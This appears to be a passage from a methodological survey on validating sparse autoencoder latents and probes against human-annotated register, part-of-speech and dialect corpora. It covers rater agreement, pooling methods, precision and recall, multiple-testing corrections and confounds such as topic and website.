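The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) has register labels on whole web pages. The Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) has a grammatical label on every word. Dialect corpora record who the speakers are. Two well-known ones are the International Corpus of English (ICE), which has a separate collection for each country, and the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL).

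| Corpus | Size | Categories | Source of the labels | Useful for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | About 48,000 web pages | 8 registers, 47 subregisters | Four paid internet users per page | Probes, single latents and descriptions that concern whole texts |
| GUM | 252,284 tokens | 17 word classes | Students at Georgetown University | Probes, single latents and descriptions that concern words |
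| ICE | 1 million words per country | Country and type of text | Compilers' records | Probes and single latents for national dialects |
| CORAAL | Over 220 interviews | Region, age and other details of the speakers | Interviewers' records | Probes and single latents for one dialect, given a comparable corpus of other speakers |

For the claim that a model uses a feature, a corpus can only supply the prompts for an intervention.

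### Register labels from internet users

Biber, Egbert and Davies, in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, describe how they collected CORE. In late 2012 they ran Google searches for common three-word sequences such as *is not the*, which favour no particular topic, and saved 800 to 1,000 links for each. From the results they drew a random sample of about 53,000 pages from five English-speaking countries, leaving out pages with fewer than 75 words. Some pages had disappeared or consisted mostly of photos, so about 48,000 remained. (The exact total differs slightly between publications.)

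For *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, Egbert, Biber and Davies hired 908 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site for small paid tasks, at 11 cents a page. Four people labelled each page. In early trials, raters named the register directly, and agreement was sometimes below 50%. The researchers replaced this with a series of simple questions about the situation. Raters first decide whether the text was originally spoken or written and, if it was written, whether it is a discussion among several people. If it is not, they decide whether its purpose is to narrate, describe, give an opinion, persuade with facts, instruct, or express something in lyrics. The answers lead to one of eight registers, and the rater then picks a subregister from a short list.

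None of these questions is about grammar, so the labels don't depend on Biber's linguistic features or on any language model. A latent that matches both the labels and a dimension score has therefore passed two largely separate tests.

CORE covers registers very unevenly. Among the pages on which at least three raters chose the same register, 46% are narrative, mostly news and sport, and only 1% are spoken. These pages include just 197 research articles and 41 encyclopedia articles. CORE has no category for ordinary conversation, and no social media. So it is a poor choice for checking a latent that supposedly separates academic prose from conversation, the most familiar contrast in register research.

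### How far the raters agreed

The table below shows how the four votes on each page split, with page counts from Egbert and colleagues. The last column applies a rule from *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2022), under which a page gets every label that at least two raters chose. Laippala and colleagues also released the full corpus under an open licence.

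| Votes | Pages | Share | Pairs of raters that agree | Register labels in the 2022 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 17,511 | 36.4% | 6 of 6 | One |
| 3–1 | 15,684 | 32.6% | 3 of 6 | One |
| 2–2 | 5,682 | 11.8% | 2 of 6 | Two |
| 2–1–1 | 8,515 | 17.7% | 1 of 6 | One |
| 1–1–1–1 | 755 | 1.6% | 0 of 6 | None |

Averaged over all pages, two raters of the same page agreed about 60% of the time. Some of that is luck, since narrative is so common. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

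$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement between pairs of raters, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if raters chose at random but picked each register as often as they actually did. Egbert and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47, which is "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb and implies that $P_e$ is about 0.24. For subregisters, kappa was 0.40, and at least three raters agreed on only 51% of pages.

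Agreement also depends heavily on the register. Of the pages that at least three raters labeled interactive discussion, all four agreed on 86%. For informational persuasion, mostly descriptions of things for sale, the figure was 27%. The labels are therefore a much more reliable reference for checking a latent for forum discussions than one for persuasive writing.

Better annotators might agree more often. Skantsi and Laippala report in *Analyzing the unrestricted web* that well-trained annotators labelled a Finnish counterpart of CORE reliably. But Egbert and colleagues cite earlier work in which even linguists agreed poorly on random web pages, and Biber and colleagues thought their paid raters did better work than student volunteers usually do, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the pages themselves.

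### Hybrid texts and continuous scales

A blog post about a council meeting may report what happened and complain about it. If two raters call it narrative and two call it opinion, both labels are reasonable. Egbert and colleagues call such pages hybrids. They count a combination of labels as a hybrid register if it occurs on at least 100 pages, which let them place over 95% of the corpus in a register or a hybrid. They stress that the hybrids are exploratory.

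Two of the 28 possible register pairs, narrative with information and narrative with opinion, account for 60% of the 2–2 splits. This is weak evidence that hybrids are real, because narrative, information and opinion are the three most common registers, so careless raters would often produce the same pairs. Laippala and colleagues cite better evidence from studies in which hybrid pages combined linguistic characteristics of several registers.

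Under their own rule, nearly one page in five gets a single register label from a 2–1–1 vote, even though half the raters chose something else. This is a drawback for anyone checking a latent, because these pages are labeled the same way as pages with a unanimous vote.

Some linguists would rather replace classes with continuous measures. Laippala and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal by Biber and others to place web texts in a continuous space, and a 2018 method by Serge Sharoff that rates each text by its similarity to prototypes such as informative reporting and argumentation. A news report with one angry paragraph and one with none get the same class label, but a scale can separate them. Laippala and colleagues accept the theoretical case but kept labels because current classifiers need them.

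A researcher checking a latent has less need for classes. Latents activate to different degrees, so the researcher can test whether a latent for opinion activates more strongly on pages with more opinion. If the individual votes are available, the number of raters who chose "opinion" gives a rough scale from 0 to 4. This count measures how many people noticed the opinion rather than how much there was, but it uses information that a single label discards. Dimension scores are continuous and need no raters, but they measure grammar rather than the situation.

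### The limit on any score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are opinion pieces, but the labels miss 40 of them and wrongly include 40 others. A latent that fires on exactly the 200 real opinion pieces is a perfect detector, but measured against these labels, its precision, recall and $F_1$ would all be 0.80. Another latent could score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the labels.

Nobody knows the true labels, but we can estimate how well a person would do by comparing one rater's answer with the majority of the other three. The answer always matches on a unanimous page, and it matches three times out of four on a 3–1 page. On a 2–2 page it never matches, because removing one vote leaves a 2–1 majority for the other register. On a 2–1–1 page, either it doesn't match or there is no majority to compare it with. Over all the pages where the other three have a majority, a typical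 rater matches it 68% of the time.

This is a benchmark rather than a strict ceiling, because a probe trained on thousands of labels can learn the usual answer and beat most individuals. But 70% accuracy against labels like these would be a good result. Laippala and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on most of CORE, and its best $F_1$ was 68% for registers and subregisters together. That task is harder, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but we shouldn't expect an untrained latent to do much better.

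The raters also had more information than the model, because they followed a link to the live page and saw its layout, pictures and site name, while the corpus contains only the main text. Biber and colleagues note that people recognize blogs easily because the pages are often labeled as blogs. A latent that merely detects the word *blog* will do well if that label is in the main text, but even an excellent latent may fail if the label was only in a banner.

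Testing only on pages with unanimous votes makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Opinion is the register of 23% of the pages with a 3–1 vote but only 11% of the unanimous ones. It's better to report results with and without this restriction, along with the human figure for the same pages.

The labels also apply to whole pages, and not every passage is typical of its page. Laippala and colleagues found that the beginning of a page indicated its register best, and Repo (2026), in *Machine Learning in Modeling Historical Registers*, found the same in eighteenth-century texts. A researcher who tests a latent on short passages should therefore take them all from the same part of the page.

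### Word labels and dialect labels

GUM avoids this problem because each word has its own label. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) chose it partly for its range of genres, which include academic, legal, news and social media texts. Its labels follow Universal Dependencies, a set of guidelines for annotating grammar in many languages. They cover 17 word classes and details such as number and tense, so researchers can test a description like "plural nouns" word by word. The labels also make near misses easy to find, such as *sleep* as a noun and *sleep* as a verb.

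The annotation guidelines settle difficult cases by rule, and a model might reasonably classify those cases differently. For example, *coffee* in *coffee cup* is tagged as a noun, although it modifies *cup* much as an adjective would. A latent for words that modify nouns would therefore seem to make errors on such words when compared with the adjective tags.

GUM is too small for much work on whole registers. If its 252,284 tokens were split evenly over ten genres, each genre would have about 25 texts of 1,000 tokens. That is plenty for testing whether a latent that detects nouns works as well in legal texts as in blogs, but not for deciding whether a latent tracks legal writing.

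The main danger with dialect corpora is mistaking register for dialect. CORAAL consists entirely of interviews, so a researcher has to compare it with interviews of other speakers. If the comparison is with American news reports, a probe can separate the two perfectly by detecting speech. ICE is designed to avoid this problem. Each country's collection is meant to have 500 texts of about 2,000 words in the same mix of types, including 90 face-to-face conversations and 40 pieces of academic writing, so a researcher can compare Indian conversation with New Zealand conversation. ICE is also a better source than CORE for comparing conversation with academic prose. However, all its speakers and writers are adults educated in English, so it is less useful for studying social dialects. Most of its grammatical tags are automatic and uncorrected, with the British collection the main exception.

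A dialect label describes the speaker, so some excerpts of that person's speech may contain none of the dialect's features. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) looked for five grammatical features of the dialect in 100 five-turn excerpts from CORAAL and found none in 37 of them. This was even though they had used only 48 interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, because people may use more standard forms with a stranger. A latent that responds to the grammar of African American English should therefore be inactive on much of the corpus, and a researcher who counts every excerpt as a positive example would underrate it.

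### When a language model supplies the labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to produce, so researchers may want to use a language model instead. De Timmerman and colleagues tested how well this works for the same five features, which include habitual *be* (*he be walking to school*) and the omission of *is* or *are* (*she fun*). A linguist labelled the excerpts by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning, and GPT-4.1 mini then labelled each excerpt for the presence or absence of each feature, with five votes per label.

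With a basic prompt, the models found nearly everything the linguist had found, with recall between 0.92 and 0.99. But they also reported many features that weren't there. Precision was 0.74 for Gemini with reasoning and about 0.5 for the two setups without reasoning. For verbs without the third-person *-s* (*when he come down here*), more than three-quarters of the reports from those two setups were wrong. The models usually misjudged real quotes rather than making up evidence, for example by marking *it was four of us* as a missing form of *to be*.

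Each model then wrote its own prompt after being warned that it reported too much. This raised precision by about 0.1, though GPT-4.1 mini also began to miss many real cases. Gemini with reasoning reached an $F_1$ of 0.91, which might be good enough for some checks. These were small models from April 2025, and newer ones may do better. The human reference has weaknesses too. A single linguist produced it, no speaker of the dialect was available to help, and some features occurred in as few as 11 excerpts.

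Errors like these would badly distort a check. Suppose a feature occurs in 20 excerpts, and a model correctly labels 19 of them but also wrongly labels 20 others as containing it. Measured against the model's labels, a latent that fires on exactly the right 20 excerpts would seem to miss about half the cases, with a recall of only 0.49 and an $F_1$ of 0.64. A worse latent that fires on anything that sounds like African American English might well score higher.

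Labels from a model also make it harder to tell which pages are difficult to classify. When four people split 2–2 over a page's register, their disagreement suggests that the page is a difficult case. Taking five votes from one model mainly measures the model's consistency, which can be high even when its labels are wrong.

The problem gets worse when models write the texts too. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used CORE alongside passages that Mistral-7B wrote and GPT-4 Turbo sorted into categories, with people removing the mistakes. Probes scored far higher on the generated passages, but these had fewer categories, and a model asked to write instructions will probably produce very typical ones. The high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would work on ordinary web pages.

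A compromise is to train a classifier on human labels and use it to label more text. Repo did this with early American documents, then applied the classifier to a much larger collection of eighteenth-century books. It worked well for letters and court cases, but hybrid texts, scanning errors and differences between the collections caused problems. Anyone who uses such labels should check a sample from the new corpus by hand.

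### Register and the training data

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on CORE-style labels to sort a huge collection of web text by register. They then trained small models from scratch, each with 1.71 billion parameters, for up to 100 billion tokens. Most of the models were trained on a single register, and everything else about the training was the same.

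The register of the training text made a large difference to scores on standard benchmarks. The model trained on how-to pages was among the best at questions about physical objects and among the worst on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations. The news model was one of the weakest overall, far below the model trained on the wider narrative register, which includes news. No model trained on a single register beat the one trained on the unsorted mixture, but a model trained on pages that the classifier had labelled as both how-to and informational did. This is a further reason to treat hybrids as a distinct kind of text rather than as failed labels.

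So register labels track something in the training data that affects what a model learns, but it may not be register itself. How-to pages mention many tools and materials, which could explain the results on physical objects even if the pages' grammar had no effect. The benchmarks also don't show whether any of the models represents register internally.

The collection also suggests how unevenly models encounter registers. It contains about 695 billion tokens of informational description but only 32 billion of spoken text and 20 billion of lyrics. In a sparse autoencoder trained on a similar mixture, latents for the rarer registers would reduce the training loss much less than latents for the common ones.

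CORE's pages were on the open web in 2012, so they are probably in the training data of many models. This matters less than it would for an exam, where a model could repeat answers it had seen. The web pages don't come with their register labels, and checking a latent doesn't require the model to produce a label.

Overlap can still cause other problems. Websites copy news reports more often than forum posts, so a model may have memorized more of them, and a latent that responds to memorized text would look like a latent for news. The risk is greater if a language model supplies the labels, because the labels of CORE and GUM are online too. The model might reproduce them from memory and seem more accurate than it would be on new texts. Myntti and colleagues raise a similar worry about their benchmarks. The classifier may have put leaked test questions mostly into certain registers, which would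 give models trained on those registers an unfair advantage.

The most direct test is to collect a few hundred pages published after the model's training data ends, have people label them using the same questions, and check whether the latent performs as well on them. However, the new pages may include text written by AI, which may differ in register from human writing. CORE and ICE are old enough that no large language model wrote any of their texts.

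## Scoring latents and probes against register measures

A latent has a separate activation on every token, but a register label or a dimension score describes a whole text. A latent for passives can correctly fire on both *was followed* in a research article and *was stolen* in a chat between friends. The difference between the two registers is that the article has more passives per thousand words. So a researcher has to turn thousands of activations into one number per text before comparing them with register measures, and a poorly chosen method can produce a number that mostly measures the text's length.

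### Matching tokens to words

Annotators and taggers label words, so each word needs an activation. Bondielli and colleagues match words to tokens by character position. If a word runs from character $a$ to character $b$ and a token runs from $s$ to $e$, they overlap when

$$s < b \quad\text{and}\quad e > a$$

Many words span several tokens. For these words, they use the activations on the leftmost token, because the word's identity first becomes available to the model there and because averaging in later tokens might dilute the signal.

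This choice is debatable for a model that reads from left to right. If a tokenizer splits *insomnia* into *ins*, *omn* and *ia*, the text up to *ins* does not determine whether the word is *insomnia* or *insects*. The problem is worse for nominalizations, which linguists recognize by endings such as *-tion* and *-ment*, so a latent for them may fire only on the last piece. One solution is to count a word as a hit if the latent fires on any of its pieces. That gives long words more chances to count as hits, so it is worth checking whether the results change when only the last piece counts.

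GUM treats *couldn't* as two words, *could* and *n't*, but a tokenizer may split it into *couldn* and *'t*. The token *couldn* then overlaps both words, so the leftmost rule assigns its activations to both and ignores those on *'t*. A latent that fires reliably on *'t* would seem to miss every negative contraction split this way. Since contractions help define Dimension 1, a researcher should check some of these cases by hand.

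Each word should also count only once. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) looked for latents that respond to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian, and treated every token of a slang term as a separate observation. The English terms were nearly always one token long, while the Hebrew and Russian ones averaged almost 1.9 tokens. Pooling the languages to calculate precision and recall therefore gave each Hebrew or Russian example nearly twice the weight of an English one.

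For the same reason, rates should be per 1,000 words, not per 1,000 tokens. Suppose a latent fires on 20 words per 1,000 in both conversation and chemistry papers, but the conversation has 1.2 tokens per word and the papers have 1.6. The rates per 1,000 tokens would be 16.7 and 12.5, and the latent would seem to fire more often in conversation.

### From words to whole texts

Turning activations on single tokens into one number for a text is called pooling. Mean pooling averages the activations over all the tokens, and max pooling keeps only the highest. A third method is to count the words on which the latent fires and divide by the length of the text:

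$$q_i(t) = 1000 \times \frac{\text{words in text } t \text{ on which latent } i \text{ fires}}{\text{words in text } t}$$

This is how linguists count passives or pronouns. The three methods can rank the same texts very differently, as in this invented example, where every word is one token:

| Text | Words | Where the latent fires | Mean | Maximum | Firings per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
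| Chat | 500 | 20 words at strength 2 | 0.08 | 2 | 40 |
| Report | 2,000 | 9 words at strength 2, one at 6 | 0.012 | 6 | 5 |
| Short note | 100 | 1 word at strength 8 | 0.08 | 8 | 10 |

The latent fires far more frequently in the chat than in the other texts, but max pooling ranks the chat last. Mean pooling can't distinguish the chat from the note, which has a single strong firing.

Max pooling is suited to checking whether a text mentions something at all. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to list the concepts in each text and then compares those lists across collections. Max pooling is poorly suited to register, because nearly every long text contains at least one passive.

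It also rises with length. If a latent fires at random on one token in 1,000, the chance that it fires at least once in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{T}$$

This is about 10% for 100 tokens and 86% for 2,000 tokens. If the academic texts in a test set are long and the forum posts are short, a latent unrelated to register will seem to detect academic prose.

Clarke and Grieve (2019), in *Stylistic variation on the Donald Trump Twitter account*, recorded only whether each linguistic feature was present in a tweet, because rates are unreliable in texts that average 17 words. Longer tweets tend to contain more of the features, so the study included tweet length in the analysis to see how well it predicted each dimension. A latent's maximum can also rise with text length, so anyone who uses max pooling should at least calculate the correlation between the two.

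Some studies add up the activations instead, and a sum grows with text length even more directly. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search, found that sums worked slightly better than maximums and suggests that this is because a maximum discards repeated weaker firings. The finding is relevant here because register depends on repeated firings. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) got good results by summing each latent's activations over the text and recording only whether the sum was above 1. But its tasks included detecting toxic comments and attempts to get around a model's safety training, where one phrase may be enough to classify the text.

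Rates don't remove every effect of text length. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that respond to the beginnings of sentences or paragraphs, and others that track position in the context. A latent that activates only after the thousandth token will have a rate of zero in any shorter text. The simplest fix is to cut all texts to the same length, but short excerpts make rates unreliable. Clarke and Grieve note that multidimensional analysis is generally limited to texts of more than 500 or 1,000 words.

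Averaging the model's activations before applying the SAE gives different results, because the ReLU turns negative values into zero. Suppose a latent's value before the ReLU is 3 on one token and −1 on nine others. Applying the ReLU first gives an average of 0.3. Averaging first gives −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the latent appears to be off. An SAE trained on single tokens should therefore be applied to each token before averaging.

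Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They argue that token-by-token training favours latents for details of wording and formatting. In random samples of 1,000 latents, 34.8% from the passage-level SAE represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% from a standard SAE. A latent qualified if its strongest contexts shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain. This test only partly suits register, because a good latent for contractions would fail it but could be very useful for measuring Dimension 1. Another version of the SAE learned to predict the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. This should favour register, which tends to stay the same throughout a text, but also topic, for the same reason.

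### Scoring one latent

Suppose a test set has 2,000 texts of 1,000 words each, and 400 of them are online discussions. A researcher wants to know whether a latent detects discussions, and decides beforehand to count it as firing in a text if it is active on at least five words.

| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Other texts | 160 | 1,440 | 1,600 |

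Recall is 300/400, or 0.75. Precision is 300/460, or 0.65, and $F_1$ is 0.70. The difference in firing frequency, which Kialy and colleagues use to rank latents, is

$$\Delta = P(\text{fires}\mid\text{discussion}) - P(\text{fires}\mid\text{other}) = 0.75 - 0.10 = 0.65$$

Precision and $F_1$ depend on the share of discussions in the test set. If only 100 of the 2,000 texts were discussions and the latent fired at the same rates as before, it would fire in 75 discussions and 190 other texts. Recall and $\Delta$ would stay the same, but precision would fall to 0.28 and $F_1$ to 0.41. Precision on a test set with plenty of discussions is therefore a poor guide to precision on a collection where they are rare. A useless latent that fires in every text has a $\Delta$ of zero, but its $F_1$ on the original test set is 0.33.

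$\Delta$ favours latents that fire often. A latent that fires in 1% of discussions and nowhere else has perfect precision but a $\Delta$ of only 0.01. One of the slang latents that Kialy and colleagues found had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.24, so it was nearly always right when it fired but missed about three-quarters of the slang. A single score would not show both facts, so researchers should report precision and recall separately. Neither figure is stable for latents that fire rarely. Kialy's team calculated them only for latents that fired on at least 5% of the slang tokens and at least ten times overall.

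Recall needs particular attention because a latent's description is based on examples on which it fired. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model such examples, asked it for similar texts, and checked whether the latent fired on those too. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. An annotated corpus can reveal the same failure without needing a model to generate texts.

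The example above counts texts rather than tokens because a single text can distort a token count. One enormous thread about a football match, for instance, could supply half of a latent's firings on discussions. *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses* (Egbert and Biber, 2018) describes the same problem for keywords. The usual statistics treat a corpus as one homogeneous whole, so a word that is very frequent in a few travel blogs can look typical of travel blogs in general. Egbert and Biber recommend counting how many texts contain the word. A text count treats five firings in a text the same as fifty, so it is best to report the average rate in each group of texts as well.

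### Dimension scores and probes

A dimension score is continuous, so the natural comparison is the correlation between a latent's rate $q_i(t)$ and the score $D_d(t)$ across all texts. Simulation scoring uses the same formula, but over tokens instead of texts. MAT, which Milička and colleagues also used, supplies the reference scores.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) applies a similar method to a different text measure, intrinsic dimension. This measure estimates how many degrees of freedom a model's activations have over a text, and it is lower for scientific papers than for fiction. The researchers summed each latent's activations over a text and looked for the latents whose sums correlated most strongly with intrinsic dimension. Several latents for formal academic writing had correlations between −0.30 and −0.36. These are modest, since a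 correlation of 0.36 explains only 13% of the variance, but each came from a single latent out of about 16,000.

A latent can correlate highly with a dimension score just because it distinguishes the registers in the sample. For example, if half the texts are conversations and half are academic articles, a latent that detects speaker names in transcripts will correlate strongly with Dimension 1. The researcher can check for this by recalculating the correlation within each register. The speaker-name latent's correlation would then be close to zero, while a latent that tracks the dimension should still be more active in conversations with higher Dimension 1 scores.

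Contractions count towards the Dimension 1 score, so a latent that only detects contractions is bound to correlate with it. Removing contractions from the score and recalculating the correlation helps only partly, because contractions tend to occur with the other features in the score. The researcher should also compare the latent with the rate of each linguistic feature. If the latent has a correlation of 0.95 with contractions and 0.60 with Dimension 1, "contractions" is the better description.

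A probe needs a stricter test, because it has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit the texts it was trained on almost perfectly. For register labels, the researcher trains it on some of the texts and calculates precision, recall and $F_1$ on the rest. For a dimension score, the usual measure is the share of variance that the probe's predictions $\hat{D}(t)$ explain on the held-out texts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \big(D(t)-\hat{D}(t)\big)^2}{\sum_t \big(D(t)-\bar{D}\big)^2}$$

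Always predicting the average $\bar{D}$ gives a score of zero, and a bad probe can score lower. Gallifant and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the texts into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Pages from one website should all go into the same part, or the probe may rely on features of the website. They also compared their classifiers with one that used only word counts. Register studies need a baseline like this even more, along with the controls for topic and vocabulary in the next section.

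### One latent or a group

Whether to score one latent or a group depends on the claim. If someone claims that latent 4,210 represents academic prose, or if the latent has a description, it must be scored alone. If the claim is that an SAE has separated academic prose from other registers, scoring a group is fairer, because several latents may each respond to part of the register. This often happens because a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" latent that doesn't fire on algebra because a separate "algebra" latent does.

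Bondielli and colleagues measure groups by coverage. For a category $c$, they train a probe on the latents and rank the latents by their weights. Coverage is the share of the category's words on which at least one of the top $k$ latents fires:

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{words of category } c \text{ on which any of the top } k \text{ latents fires}}{\text{all words of category } c}$$

The size of the group is the smallest $k$ for which coverage reaches 95%. If it takes 60 latents to reach that coverage for nouns and 5 for determiners, the SAE represents determiners more compactly.

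Coverage is a form of recall, so on its own it proves little. A single latent that fires on every word has a coverage of 100% for every category. For this reason the study also records how often each group fires on words from the other categories. If $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of words in category $c$ on which the group for $c'$ fires, then the distinctiveness of $c$ is

$$\text{Dist}(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

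The score equals 1 if only the right group fires on words of category $c$, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if all 17 groups fire equally often. The average on held-out text was 0.27. Since the right group fired about 95% of the time, this means three or four groups were active on a typical word.

For whole texts, the "any latent" rule quickly produces too many false positives as the group grows. Suppose each latent in a group fires in 10% of the texts that are not discussions, independently of the others. With ten latents, at least one will fire in $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of those texts. A weighted sum of the latents' rates works much better, and fitting the weights amounts to training a probe on the latents.

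*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) shows one way to choose the latents for such a sum. The researchers standardized the activations, kept the 16 to 256 latents that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. When two latents carry the same information, such a penalty may keep either one, almost at random, so they fitted the classifier several times and ranked the latents by median position. For register, the number of latents should also be chosen on the training texts, since adding latents nearly always improves the fit there.

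### The cost of searching

So far the researcher has had a particular latent in mind, but researchers often search an entire SAE for the latents that best match a register. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that the expected number of false hits is the number of tests times the significance level. With 131,072 latents and a level of 5%, about 6,550 would pass the test even if none had anything to do with register.

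The best of those false hits can have a high $\Delta$ when the test set is small. Suppose all 131,072 latents fire in 23% of texts, like the one in the discussion example, but independently of register and of each other. In a test set of 2,000 texts with 400 discussions, the highest $\Delta$ would be about 0.10. With 100 texts and 20 discussions, it would be about 0.5. So a $\Delta$ of 0.65 on 2,000 texts can't be due to chance, but a similar figure from a small test set is suspect if it is the highest found in a large search.

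The standard remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 131,072, which keeps the risk of even one false hit below 5%. In the 2,000-text example, a latent that fires in 23% of texts would pass the uncorrected test with a $\Delta$ of just 0.05, and it would need 0.12 after the correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false hits among the latents that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

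$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, such as 5%. That latent and all those before it pass. For a list of candidates that somebody will go on to examine, this is usually good enough.

Latents are often correlated with each other, so it is hard to tell which of them have their own connection to the labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. A copy has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels, and a latent passes only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its copy does. In a test on sentiment, 129 of 512 very active latents passed, with the expected share of false positives among them limited to 10%.

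Shuffling the labels is another remedy, and it needs fewer statistical assumptions. The researcher assigns the register labels to the texts at random, repeats the analysis, and does this $R$ times. If $T$ is the real score and $T^{(r)}$ is the score from shuffle $r$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T^{(r)} \ge T\}}{R+1}$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this formula and notes that adding one keeps the p-value from being exactly zero. The smallest possible p-value is then $1/(R+1)$, so a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 latents would require more than 2.6 million shuffles. An alternative that needs fewer shuffles is to record the highest score that any latent gets in each shuffle and compare the highest score on the unshuffled data with those. A thousand shuffles are then plenty, because each one repeats the search over all the latents.

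Kialy and colleagues took the same approach to a more complicated search. They listed the 100 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in each of their three languages and found that 9 appeared in all three lists at one layer of the model and 10 at another. They then shuffled the labels 10,000 times and rebuilt the lists each time. The average overlap was 0.74 and the highest was 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In a study of register, the shuffling should move the labels of whole texts, because words from one text resemble each other and shuffling their labels individually would make weak results look significant.

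The last remedy is a held-out set. The researcher uses only one half of the texts to choose the latent, firing threshold, model layer and pooling method, then reports the latent's score on the other half. This corrects for the inflated score that comes from picking the best of many latents, which a significance test doesn't do. It works only once, because a researcher who searches again after a disappointing result is starting to fit those choices to the second half too.

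None of this shows what a latent responds to. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Nick and Lily published early results from the project by Jiang and colleagues, including the latents that best distinguished answers written in different tones. The third-ranked latent for an "organized" tone was described as "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". It may have ranked that high by chance. But the top two latents concerned questions and answers, so this one might have fired on the letter Q in "Q&A". In that case, its association with the tone was real and its description was wrong. Only reading the texts would show which explanation is right.

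### Comparing whole sets of factors

All these methods start from a category that linguists have already defined and look for latents that match it. A researcher could instead apply Biber's method to the latents themselves and see whether the same dimensions emerge. They would calculate each latent's rate in every text, run a factor analysis on the rates, and score each text on each factor.

The number of latents is the main practical obstacle. Biber's 67 linguistic features form 2,211 pairs, whereas 131,072 latents form about 8.6 billion. Ordinary factor analysis also needs more texts than variables, so the researcher would first have to drop the latents that fire in very few texts and keep one from each set of near-duplicates, without looking at Biber's scores. Principal component analysis, which the geometric method uses, can handle more variables than texts.

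The new factors can be compared with Biber's dimensions by correlating the texts' scores on each. Their loadings can't be compared directly, because one set belongs to latents and the other to linguistic features. But matching factors one to one could still be misleading, because the rotation is partly arbitrary. If Dimension 1 lies exactly halfway between two uncorrelated factors, its correlation with each is only 0.71, although together they predict it perfectly. It is therefore better to predict each of Biber's dimensions from all the new factors at once and report $R^2$ on held-out texts. On the texts used for fitting, $R^2$ would be too high, since even 20 meaningless factors fitted to 200 texts give about 0.10 on average.

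Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Linguists relate new factors to Biber's when they apply his method to a new corpus, as *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) describes, but those factors come from counts of linguistic features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) grouped texts that activate similar sets of latents and found clusters that made sense to a reader, but it used no factor analysis and no linguistic reference. The resemblance to Dimension 1 that Alkiek and colleagues found isn't such a comparison either, because their tagger already predicts Biber's features. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared how well the same tagger's features and several neural representations of style identified 40,000 authors, which doesn't show whether the neural representations vary along Biber's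 dimensions.

Jiang and colleagues searched for pairs of latents that occur in the same texts more often than expected, and their results are the most useful hint of what a factor analysis of latents might find. In a sample from the Pile, a large collection of training text, latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software, and biographical latents occurred with latents for category lists. The first pair came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second came from Wikipedia. Latents can pick out a single website, which Biber's features can't easily do because they are mostly grammatical. A factor analysis of latents would therefore need several unrelated sources for every register, or its first factors might just correspond to the websites in the corpus.

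## Ruling out topic, vocabulary and other confounds

A latent or probe can score well on a register without responding to register. Sharoff, Wu and Markert (2010), in *The Web Library of Babel*, found a clear case of this problem when they compared collections of labelled web pages. In one popular collection, every page of frequently asked questions came from one of two websites, one about hurricanes and the other about tax. Classifiers trained on this collection relied on words such as *hurricane*, *cyclone* and *tax*. A classifier that used three-letter sequences labelled 96% of the collection's pages correctly, but only 4% to 40% of the pages in seven other collections. Some of that drop came from labels that didn't match between collections, but a classifier that relied on words about hurricanes would have failed even if the labels had matched.

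Registers differ in topic, vocabulary, length, formatting and source website. Any of these can be a confound, meaning something that varies with register and could explain the score instead. Each control below rules out only some of these explanations.

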